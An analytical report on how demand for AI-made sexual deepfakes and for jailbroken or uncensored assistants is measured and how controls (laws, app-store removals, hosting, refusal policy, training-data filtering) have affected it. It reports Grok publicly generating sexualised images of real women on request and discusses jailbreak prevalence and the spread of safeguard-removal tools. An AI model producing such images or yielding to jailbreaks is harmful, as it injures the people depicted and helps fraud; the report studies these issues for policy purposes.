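The most detailed evidence comes from the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. A week later, MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the two events as a single shock because they happened too close together to separate.

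The researchers collected posts from three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They withheld the names of two to avoid sending them more visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users, and its deepfake section allows only images of adults with some public profile. Website B is an older site where users tag the pictures they upload. The third was 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

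To estimate what would have happened without the shock, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared each deepfake section with other pornographic sections of the same site. They looked for a weighted average of those sections, called a synthetic control, that had closely followed the deepfake section's activity before 28 April. Suppose a deepfake section's weekly posts had closely matched 60% of the posts in one section plus 40% of the posts in another. If that sum is 1,000 posts in a later week and the deepfake section receives 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts.

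A gap like that could also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the shock had affected that section instead. If many of them showed equally large gaps, the result for the deepfake section would be only weak evidence of an effect.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | Did it stand out from the comparison sections? |
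|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 | Yes |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 | Yes |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 | No reliable estimate | No |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable estimate | No |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | Yes, but among only ten boards |

The figures are averages over the 23 weeks after the shock, and a newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. The increase on Website A was large compared with its deepfake section's average of only about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. On 4chan, the requests board had the most unusual result of ten boards, which would happen by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline for most of the two weeks before the House vote.

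The results for Website B are hard to interpret. The tag that best matches sexual deepfakes is "Fakes", which is for pictures altered to look like someone else, and it showed no clear change. Pictures tagged "AI-generated" can show people who do not exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may also have changed how they tagged their uploads.

They conclude that the shock mostly moved activity to other sites. Their own figures suggest this can be only part of the explanation. Over about seven years, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts. Even if every contributor had moved there, they would have had to post far more than before to account for the increase. Some people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere, but something else was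 probably adding to the growth.

One possible explanation is that AI image and video tools improved during 2025, which could have made deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography with or without a new law. The synthetic control cannot account for this, because the comparison sections did not depend on those tools in the same way. Activity on Website A also began to exceed the predicted level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the shock to that date, the estimated increase was similar, at 763 posts a week, but this does not establish which event was responsible.

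The study is good evidence that posting on these three sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure made it grow. It does not show whether the total number of sexual deepfakes rose or fell, because the researchers did not subtract those that disappeared with MrDeepfakes or track every other site. It also provides little evidence about the removal duty, which began eight months after the data ended.

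The study also doesn't cover casual use of nudification apps, because it counts forum posts. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and shows it to two friends wouldn't appear in that count. People who register with a forum and upload regularly are probably among the hardest to discourage, so their persistence is a poor guide to what everyone else would do.

### Grok as a test of friction

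A few months later, the chatbot Grok provided something close to the opposite test. Grok is made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025, a user who saw a woman's photograph on X could reply to it, tag Grok, and ask for a version showing her in a transparent bikini. Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation. The user didn't have to find an app or upload a photograph, and at first didn't have to pay.

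ISD searched X for requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 made between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them between the end of December and 11 January. The search counted requests rather than images and could find only certain wordings. In January, the Guardian reported research that estimated Grok had made millions of sexualised images in a month. Both figures imply that a very large number of people tried something few of them would have attempted with a specialised tool.

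On 9 January X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. On 14 January it added filters against undressing people and blocked some images in countries where they are illegal. By the time ISD finished its research, Grok appeared to have stopped producing the images.

Requests fell from a peak of roughly 100,000 a week to about 8,000 a week in February and about 3,400 in March, a drop of around 97% from the peak. Unlike the booter takedowns, this restriction was not followed by a recovery within weeks.

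It is harder to say how much of the fall the restrictions caused. The busiest period ended on 11 January, two days after the paywall and three days before the filters. This could mean that the paywall caused much of the fall, or that the craze was already fading. News coverage peaked at the same time and may have made more people aware of the feature while it lasted. The three restrictions came within a week of one another, so the figures cannot show the separate effects of price, filtering and location.

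People still posted about 48,000 requests in February and March, even though Grok was no longer complying. Some may have been jokes or attempts to intimidate the woman in the picture, which work even if Grok produces no image. Others seem to have come from a minority who kept trying to get images. Nobody tracked how many of the people who gave up on Grok went on to a nudification site.

Despite these doubts, the episode is the best evidence that ease of use matters. The number of people who wanted such images is unlikely to have risen and fallen so sharply within a few weeks. The effort involved changed, and so did the number of people who had just seen someone else make them. The control was also unusually easy to apply, because one company ran the model and could change its behaviour for everyone at once.

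Public pressure seems to have achieved this before any penalty did. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened parallel investigations. The EU began its own in late January, after both sets of restrictions were in place. The filters did not affect existing images, and ISD could still find some from December on X in late March.

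### App stores, advertising and search

Most nudification tools have no single owner who can switch them off, but they rely on ordinary companies to reach their customers. App stores are probably the most important of these for young people, since most of the deepfake makers in Thorn's survey found their app in one.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though many presumably wanted them for something else. Google and Apple deleted most of the apps. ISD still found many such apps when it searched the stores in March, but the same searches in June returned none.

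A curious teenager would now have more trouble finding a tool, but that does not show that fewer people are making images. The searches used common terms such as "undress", so they would miss apps described as photo editors or face-swapping tools, many of which have no safeguards. Comparing downloads before and after the removals would be more informative, but only Apple and Google have complete figures.

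Advertising has been harder to remove. Meta announced action against nudification apps in June 2025, yet Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 such tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after 10 September that year. Ads are easy to replace. ISD describes networks of pages that use stock photographs and identical text, so removing one page leaves the others running.

ISD's traffic estimates give a rough idea of how much each route matters. The ten busiest sites received their visits from these sources between December 2025 and February 2026:

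| How people arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, by typing the address or using a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Display advertisements account for less than 3% of the sites' visits in the table, but removing them all could reduce visits by more than that. Someone who discovers a site through an advertisement and returns directly nine times counts as one advertising visit and nine direct ones. Advertising and search therefore probably account for a larger share of new users than of visits, and new users are the most likely to be discouraged by a little friction.

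By the spring of 2026, search engines had done little to stop people from finding nudification tools. Simple queries on Google, Bing and Yahoo led to the tools from the first page of results, often through articles ranking the "best" ones, including one on a crochet website. When ISD asked six AI chatbots, including Grok, for a similar list, they all refused. As people move from search engines to chatbots, these refusals could make the tools harder to find, except for people who already know a site's name.

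### Hosting and payment

The websites rely on an even smaller number of suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attacks, served 104 of the 181 sites in ISD's survey. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel, so about three-quarters depended on one of these two companies. Namecheap had registered the addresses of 65 of the sites. Cloudflare was also the most common host in a separate study of 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). ISD stresses that nothing suggests these companies know their role.

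The end of MrDeepfakes shows that losing one supplier can close a large site, but it may not be typical. Newer nudification sites use standard software that operators can quickly set up with another host, and some already keep several addresses in reserve. ISD therefore thinks suppliers would have to act together and keep doing so. This fits the experience with pirated films, where blocking many sites at once did more than blocking one. If Cloudflare dropped 104 sites on the same day, users would have trouble finding one that still worked, at least until the operators moved.

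Operators have had practice in getting around payment controls, which could otherwise be another way to restrict their sites. Many sites display the logos of Visa, PayPal or Stripe. ISD examined 28 of the sites closely and found that card payments often passed through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for a bank to see what the customer is buying. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited "dealers" to collect money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and advertised earnings of $1,000–5,000 a month.

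These arrangements cost the operators something, and each extra step will lose them some customers, just as booters lost customers when PayPal acted against them. However, payment controls do not directly affect people who use only the free images, which may be all a prankster wants. Cutting off payments would leave operators less money for advertising and free samples, which might eventually discourage casual use.

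None of this had visibly shrunk the market by late 2025. Traffic to the ten leading sites Indicator tracked was roughly steady, and ClothOff, one of the best-known sites, was still gaining visitors. The major app-store removals came later, and there are no comparable figures on their effect.

### Lawsuits and seizures

San Francisco was the first public authority to sue nudification sites on a large scale. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of them, and he later added others to the case. His office traced some through companies that provided their search or payment services, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. In June 2025 one defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and a $100,000 penalty (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual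 deepfake pornography*, 2025).

By February 2026 San Francisco had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win by default against three more who had not responded. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California", only one more than eight months earlier. A site that blocks Californians can still operate everywhere else, and Californians can still reach it with a VPN.

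Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) cites legal experts who expect US lawsuits against toolmakers to also face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Those challenges go untested when a defendant settles or never appears in court.

American prosecutors have since seized the addresses of sites that publish the images. In June 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (TechSpot, 2026) reported one federal seizure. In September the Manhattan district attorney took down 12 sites that together hosted videos of more than 1,200 people, but would not say whether charges would follow (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

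Nobody has published a measurement of what either seizure achieved. Many seized booters returned quickly, which is a reason not to assume that these seizures had a lasting effect. A deepfake site may recover more slowly if the authorities also obtain its files, but seizing only the domain name does not delete them.

### The first days of the EU ban

The European ban goes further than the lawsuits because it covers every operator with customers in the EU. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that a company may still offer an AI system that has adequate technical safeguards against such images. General photo editors with these safeguards can therefore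 stay on the market.

On the first morning of the EU's ban, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm that the person in the photograph had consented.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected it because of what it showed. Eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and six produced a nude image for free. An operator could object that the test involved no real person whose consent was needed. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or test them with real pictures donated by volunteers.

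Only one of the ten seemed to have gone offline, and it was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is consistent with operators with ties to the EU having more to fear, but one site is weak evidence. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban without enforcement to a speed limit without speed cameras.

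The EU ban has applied for only a few days, which is too short a time to judge a law that depends on investigations and fines. Pressure on the companies these apps use to reach people may have an effect sooner. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission said it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep these apps off their services. Google, Apple and Meta are large companies with offices and revenue in Europe, so the Commission has far more influence over them than over an anonymous operator in Belize. The Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers are still a draft, open for public comment until January 2027.

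### Does the trade simply adapt?

Pessimists can point to a long record of people adapting to bans. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned the deepfake community on its platform in 2018. Telegram removes nudification bots when journalists report them, but replacements soon appear, often because the old bot's description already linked to a backup. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the aftermath of two laws against sex trafficking that Congress passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but within months the number of advertisements had grown and more people were visiting sites outside American jurisdiction.

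These examples show that suppliers and committed users keep going, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people give up. After the Reddit ban, the community's main replacement attracted fewer than 2,000 contributors in seven years. Being pushed off a mainstream site may have helped keep the group small, though part of the reason was that deepfakes were difficult to make for much of that time.

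The evidence from forums and Grok conflicts less than it seems to. Forum users carried on after a law passed and a site closed, but neither made it much harder to post elsewhere. Requests to Grok dropped after X started charging for the images and then stopped producing them. It is reasonable to predict that app-store removals will work more like the restrictions on Grok, since they affect people who look for a tool on impulse, although those people can still find a nudification website by searching.

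A better test would be to ask the same teenagers every few months whether they had made a sexual image of someone, and see whether their answers changed after the stores removed the apps or the EU began to fine operators. Researchers could also compare EU countries with countries that have no such ban.

### What quick removal can achieve

Removal duties are meant to help when prevention has failed. How much they help depends on how quickly an image spreads. Suppose an image gets 100 views on its first day and 20% fewer each day after that. It would eventually get 500 views. Removing it after two days would prevent 320 of them, or 64%, while removing it after a week would prevent only 21%. If views halved each day instead, removal after two days would prevent 25%.

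The 48-hour deadlines in the American and British laws start when someone reports the image, so a victim who discovers it after a month gets much less protection. Chiu argues that once an image is online, nobody can control where it goes or remove every copy. Large services can limit the spread of copies with hash matching, which compares new uploads with the digital fingerprints of images that victims have already reported. Ofcom recommends it for larger and riskier services, so that people do not have to report the same picture each time someone posts it.

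The three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied handle removal requests differently. Website B seems to honour most of them and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. Website A offers no way to make a request. On 4chan, posts usually disappear within days anyway, possibly before a moderator reads a request, although outside archives keep copies of the threads.

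Removal also does little against images shared in private group chats, where moderators are unlikely to see them. If a boy sends a fake nude of a girl to 20 classmates, most of the people whose opinion matters to her may have seen it within an hour. The harm can be severe even with so few views, so preventing the image from being made would help her far more than any takedown deadline.

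## Jailbroken and uncensored assistants

A nudification app has one main use, so its number of users gives a rough idea of how many people do harm with it. The number of people who want an assistant without safeguards is a poor guide to how many want help with a serious crime. Such an assistant may write erotica, explain how malicious software works or help plan a fraud, and most people who want one seem to have harmless purposes.

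People can get around an AI assistant's refusals in two ways. One is a jailbreak, an input that gets a company's AI model to do something its safeguards should refuse. The company still runs the model, so it can fix the weakness or close the person's account. The other is an uncensored model, which someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses. Uncensored models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their files. They can run on a home computer, where no company sees the requests.

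### How many people try to get past a refusal

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) gives some idea of how common jailbreaking is. The survey screened 3,270 UK adults in summer 2024 and found that 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users in the final sample, about a quarter had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. If those shares held for all of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, nearly five million people had tried this.

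This definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include someone who reworded a question about medicines after a refusal. Similar shares of people said they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits (14.2%), be entertained (13.4%) or get specific information (13.2%). The last reason could cover almost anything, including help with a crime. The survey is also more than two years old, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since.

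So many people try to get past refusals that an attempt reveals little about who is dangerous. If an assistant has a billion users and a quarter of them have tried a jailbreak, an investigator who looked only at those people would still have 250 million suspects. What people ask for is much more informative than the attempt itself.

### What people want from these assistants

Role-play is the best-documented motive. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. Among open-weight models, role-play made up about 52% of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and programming 15–20%. The role-play category combines games, interactive stories and adult content, so the share of erotica is unknown.

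Tokens measure text rather than people. Someone who spends an evening in a role-play may use as much text as hundreds of people who each ask one question. OpenRouter also classified only a small sample of requests, from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. A fraudster would have good reason not to agree. Staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study.

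Most of these role-players were probably using ordinary open-weight models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that only one of the 529 models available on OpenRouter in October 2025 was uncensored. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role-players partly because the models often have looser content filters. If so, many people who find commercial assistants too restrictive can get what they want without anyone removing a model's safeguards.

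*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts and 2,468 descriptions of characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters. People mainly used the site for intimate role-play (romantic, flirtatious or sexual) and for inventing stories.

Uncensored models show a similar pattern. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. They then searched the models' descriptions and tags for intended uses. A model can appear in several rows of this table.

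| Advertised use | Models | Share of all 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
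| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

These figures describe what developers offer, which may differ from what people use, because one popular model can have more users than a thousand obscure ones. But websites built on uncensored models show a similar pattern. Of the 52 that Lin and colleagues found, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

Some sexual role-play is harmful. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic service with more than 14,000 active users where some people wrote scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these scenarios and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people use uncensored models this way.

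The other motives are harder to measure. Many people find refusals annoying, but no usage data show how many seek an uncensored model for that reason. Some object on principle. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards complains that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable.

Security researchers use uncensored models to study attacks and test defences, and the police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The 413 models that advertise offensive cybersecurity could serve a defender or a criminal. There are no usage shares for fraud or violence. The table has no row for fraud, and "violent content" could mean a horror story or advice on hurting someone.

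### What a download counts

There is little data on use, and downloads are an unreliable measure of demand. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million of these, and nearly all ten are ordinary general-purpose models.

Mistral-7B-v0.1 tops the list with almost 20 million downloads. It is a base model, which means it has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and it never had any safeguards to remove. Lin and colleagues count it as uncensored because it can produce harmful content, which is reasonable if the question is what models can do. But developers download base models to build all sorts of products, so the download count is very weak evidence of how many people want an assistant that never refuses.

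The count of 11,598 models is also inflated, because about three-quarters of them are versions of other models, compressed to run on cheaper computers. A single uncensored model can therefore appear on the list many times.

Sokhansanj used a narrower method, searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may still have had their safeguards.

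Even an accurate list would not show the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face records a download whenever anyone or anything requests a model's files. Bots and automated software tests can request the same files repeatedly. A company that downloaded a model 50 times a day for testing would produce 18,250 downloads a year, more than the average per model in Lin and colleagues' study.

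Download counts can also understate use. Someone may download a model once and run it for years, or pass copies to friends. The erotic service with 14,000 active users could have downloaded each model it offered only once.

If users averaged ten of the downloads in Sokhansanj's study each, there would be 4.3 million users; if they averaged 100, there would be about 430,000. Nobody has measured the actual average number of downloads per user. Either figure would be far larger than any plausible number of would-be mass killers, but the download data are not enough to tell whether uncensored models are used widely or mainly by enthusiasts.

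WYSU reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. New software had made the method much easier to use. Supply has grown rapidly. Demand may have grown too, but enthusiasts can now produce many more models than anyone wants.

Uncensored models refuse much less often than others. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary models. The test counted partial answers as compliance. It did not check whether the advice would work, and an uncensored model can agree to help with a weapon but give useless instructions.

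### What is known about criminal and terrorist use

Criminals have shown some interest in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of the models on their list and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 of them advertised applications built on the models, for purposes such as erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. In the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the criminal chatbots that others sell.

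Finding only thirty-two listings is weak evidence that few criminals use these models. People can find the models on mainstream websites, so they have little need to discuss them on a criminal forum. Each listing could also reach many readers.

The evidence on terrorism consists mostly of individual cases. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The claim may be a boast, and it does not show that the AI gave useful answers. Dozens of terrorist plots and attacks worldwide are known to have involved some kind of AI tool. People have also used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence, so an uncensored model is not always necessary.

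These cases set only a lower limit on misuse, because when someone runs a model on their own computer, nobody else has a record of the conversation unless the police seize the machine. The cases that become public also probably involve the least careful users. But there are presumably far more fraudsters than terrorists, because fraud makes money and doesn't require a willingness to kill. Controls can also let through many more frauds than mass killings and still be adequate.

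### Do harmless users help dangerous ones?

Clymer and colleagues argue that harmless users publish ways around safeguards, which a dangerous user can then copy. This is one reason for a company not to concentrate only on dangerous users, even if they are few among the people who want these assistants.

In at least one clear case, someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended the safeguard-removal tool whose developer had told NPR that he objected to companies deciding what is acceptable. He did not make it for fraudsters, but they could use it as easily as anyone else. Lin and colleagues also found forum listings that recommended models anyone could download from Hugging Face.

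How much this matters for jailbreaks depends on how often people publish new ones and how quickly companies fix them. The average number of working public jailbreaks at any time is

*n = new jailbreaks per day × days each one keeps working*

If people publish jailbreaks at random times, the chance that at least one is working on a given day is *1 − e⁻ⁿ*. The figures below are invented.

| New jailbreaks a month | Days each one works | Average number working | Chance that at least one works |
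|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 28% |

In this example, if ten times as many jailbreaks are published, a rare attacker goes from usually finding none that work to nearly always finding one. Fixing each jailbreak ten times as quickly cancels this effect.

Good measurements of either quantity are scarce. Sokhansanj notes that companies can fix jailbreaks, but does not measure how long the fixes take. Publishing a jailbreak might also shorten how long it works, since the company can read the same forums as the criminals. A skilled attacker who kept a method secret might be able to use it for longer. A larger number of curious users could therefore make an assistant easier or harder to misuse, depending on how closely the company watches them.

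The argument also assumes that a jailbreak that works for a harmless request will work for a dangerous one. That is doubtful for biological weapons, because some companies check those requests with separate classifiers, and Anthropic's have proved hard to defeat in tests. Someone who persuades an assistant to write erotica has probably not found a way past such classifiers. The same jailbreak seems more likely to work for fraud, where a harmful request can look much like a request for ordinary business writing.

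Uncensored models fit the argument much better. The developer of the original model cannot fix a copy that is already on someone's computer, so each new uncensored model adds permanently to the supply. Removing a model's refusals also seems to affect far more than the requests its users care about. Lin and colleagues found that 84 uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malicious software but only 40% of requests for adult content. Models with safeguards answered 30% and 15%, respectively.

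Those tests used only five requests on each subject and identified refusals by looking for standard phrases, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But Sokhansanj similarly found that ordinary models refused almost all requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, while altered models complied with more than three-quarters of them. An enthusiast who alters a model to write erotica may therefore also make it capable of helping with a scam that it would otherwise have refused.

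### Permitting adult content

If many people seek jailbreaks and uncensored models for erotica, companies could reduce that demand by offering erotica to adults, just as legal streaming may have drawn some people away from pirated films. OpenAI planned to offer erotica to adults in ChatGPT, but has not done so.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" in October 2025 and said that the company should treat adults like adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI first scheduled the feature for December 2025, then for early 2026, and postponed it indefinitely in March 2026. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

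OpenAI had several reasons to stop. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The company's advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the risk to its reputation.

Separating adults from children was another problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI rather than check identity documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, it would have treated about 12 million children as adults. Checking documents would presumably be more accurate, but some adults would rather use a private uncensored model than attach their name to their sexual interests.

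In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). The company now offers a more restricted service for younger users but does not offer the more permissive one it had planned for adults.

Nobody has measured whether permitting erotica would reduce jailbreaking. OpenRouter's figures suggest that role-players switch between suppliers. In May 2025, closed models, which only their developers or approved partners can run, handled about 70% of role-play on the platform. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 42%, as open-weight models took over much of the traffic. Open-weight models may have gained because they refused fewer requests, but they were also improving and often cost less.

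Permitting erotica could reduce demand for jailbreaks by more than it reduces a dangerous user's chance of finding one that works. Suppose it halved the number of new jailbreaks, from ten a month to five. In the example above, the chance would fall only from 96% to 81%. If only one new jailbreak appeared a month, halving that rate would nearly halve the chance, from 28% to 15%. Drawing away harmless users therefore helps most when jailbreaks are already rare or short-lived.

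### Refusing fewer requests

A company can also give people less reason to seek a jailbreak by refusing only the most serious requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively when a chatbot refused directly and least negatively when it gave partial help, such as a general answer without the dangerous details. The chatbot's response explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what it should do, compared with less than 0.1% for the user's intention.

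This suggests that an assistant could often avoid annoying someone without giving them everything they asked for. But the study measured opinions about responses and did not follow people to see whether a blunt refusal led them to use a jailbreak or an uncensored model.

Narrow blocks also help a company with limited staff. If role-players are rarely refused, they have little reason to test the safeguards, so a larger share of the remaining attempts will come from people who want something dangerous. The company can then investigate those attempts more carefully. But virologists and security researchers would still run into the blocks, so companies would need some form of verified access for them.

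Fraud is the hardest case for this approach. If a company blocks only requests related to mass killing, its assistant will help some fraudsters, but blocking everything a fraudster might ask for would also mean refusing many ordinary marketing and customer service requests. Giving partial help does not solve this, because a persuasive email contains no dangerous detail that the assistant could leave out.

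### Rules for sites that host models

People can still download uncensored models even if assistants permit adult content or refuse less. Sites such as Hugging Face could remove these models, and the supply looks concentrated enough for this to have an effect. In Sokhansanj's study, one account was responsible for 21.5% of recorded downloads, the top five for 60.6%, and the top 20 for 85.8%. The largest suppliers seem to be individuals or small groups who repackage other people's models.

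Hugging Face mostly acts when users report a model. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the models on their list carried the site's "not for all audiences" label. They want hosting sites to look for uncensored models themselves. According to WYSU, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, also suggests that sites could limit access to models trained for harmful purposes.

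Closing the largest accounts would make uncensored models harder to find, which might discourage a curious user but would probably do much less to stop a determined one. A model of the most common size in Sokhansanj's study takes up only about 16 gigabytes, so anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, and it runs on a good home graphics card. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models on their list on at least one of five other sites. The developer of the removal tool says he is already preparing to keep it available if the main platforms ban uncensored models.

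Government regulation does not necessarily remove all uncensored models from a hosting site. Sokhansanj says that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, yet Lin and colleagues found 1,670 of the models on their list there. Some may have been ordinary models like Mistral's, which Chinese regulators might have no reason to remove.

That possibility complicates automatic removal. Deleting everything on Lin and colleagues' list would remove some of the most widely used models in the world, including many that nobody altered to remove safeguards. If a site deleted only models labelled "uncensored", people would learn to choose different names. Moderators could test each model's behaviour instead, but Hugging Face had more than two million models by September 2025.

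Websites that run uncensored models for their customers may be easier to control than the model files. They need powerful computers and often a way to take payments. Lin and colleagues also found that 25 of the 52 broke the licence terms of at least one model they used. Controlling these websites matters most for very large models, which few people can run at home. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to host altered versions of the most capable models, though they cannot stop people from running small ones.

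### Open-weight models and dangerous knowledge

A control that works only on closed models protects people until open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The delay may be longer or shorter for particular dangerous skills, which general benchmarks do not measure.

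The gap between closed and open-weight models has narrowed. The Decoder cites an earlier analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If a closed model gains a dangerous skill, governments and companies may have only a few months to prepare before people can download a model with a similar skill and remove its safeguards. That could be enough time to repair some software, but not to pass a law on DNA screening.

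Developers can try to make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training, because even a model altered to answer every question cannot provide information it has not learned. WYSU reports that, in early research, filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took this approach by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal. Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, so the removal does not seem to have made it uncompetitive.

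But its predecessor had scored only 33% on the same test. Removing the material erased about a sixth of the new model's improvement, and it is still far better at hacking than the old one. The removal may stop some attacks that need the missing knowledge, but the test does not measure how many.

Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove, because it draws on general programming ability that legitimate users want. Some knowledge about biological weapons is more specialised, so a developer might be able to leave it out with less effect on other abilities. Vaccine researchers and other scientists would still lose some useful help, and it is uncertain how much of the missing knowledge others could later restore.

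Filtering also helps because the two groups of users want different things. People who want erotica, role-play or fewer refusals lose almost nothing when filtering leaves a model with little information about making a virus, so they have no reason to restore that information and share the resulting model. A would-be attacker would have to restore it alone or find one of the few other people who want the same thing.
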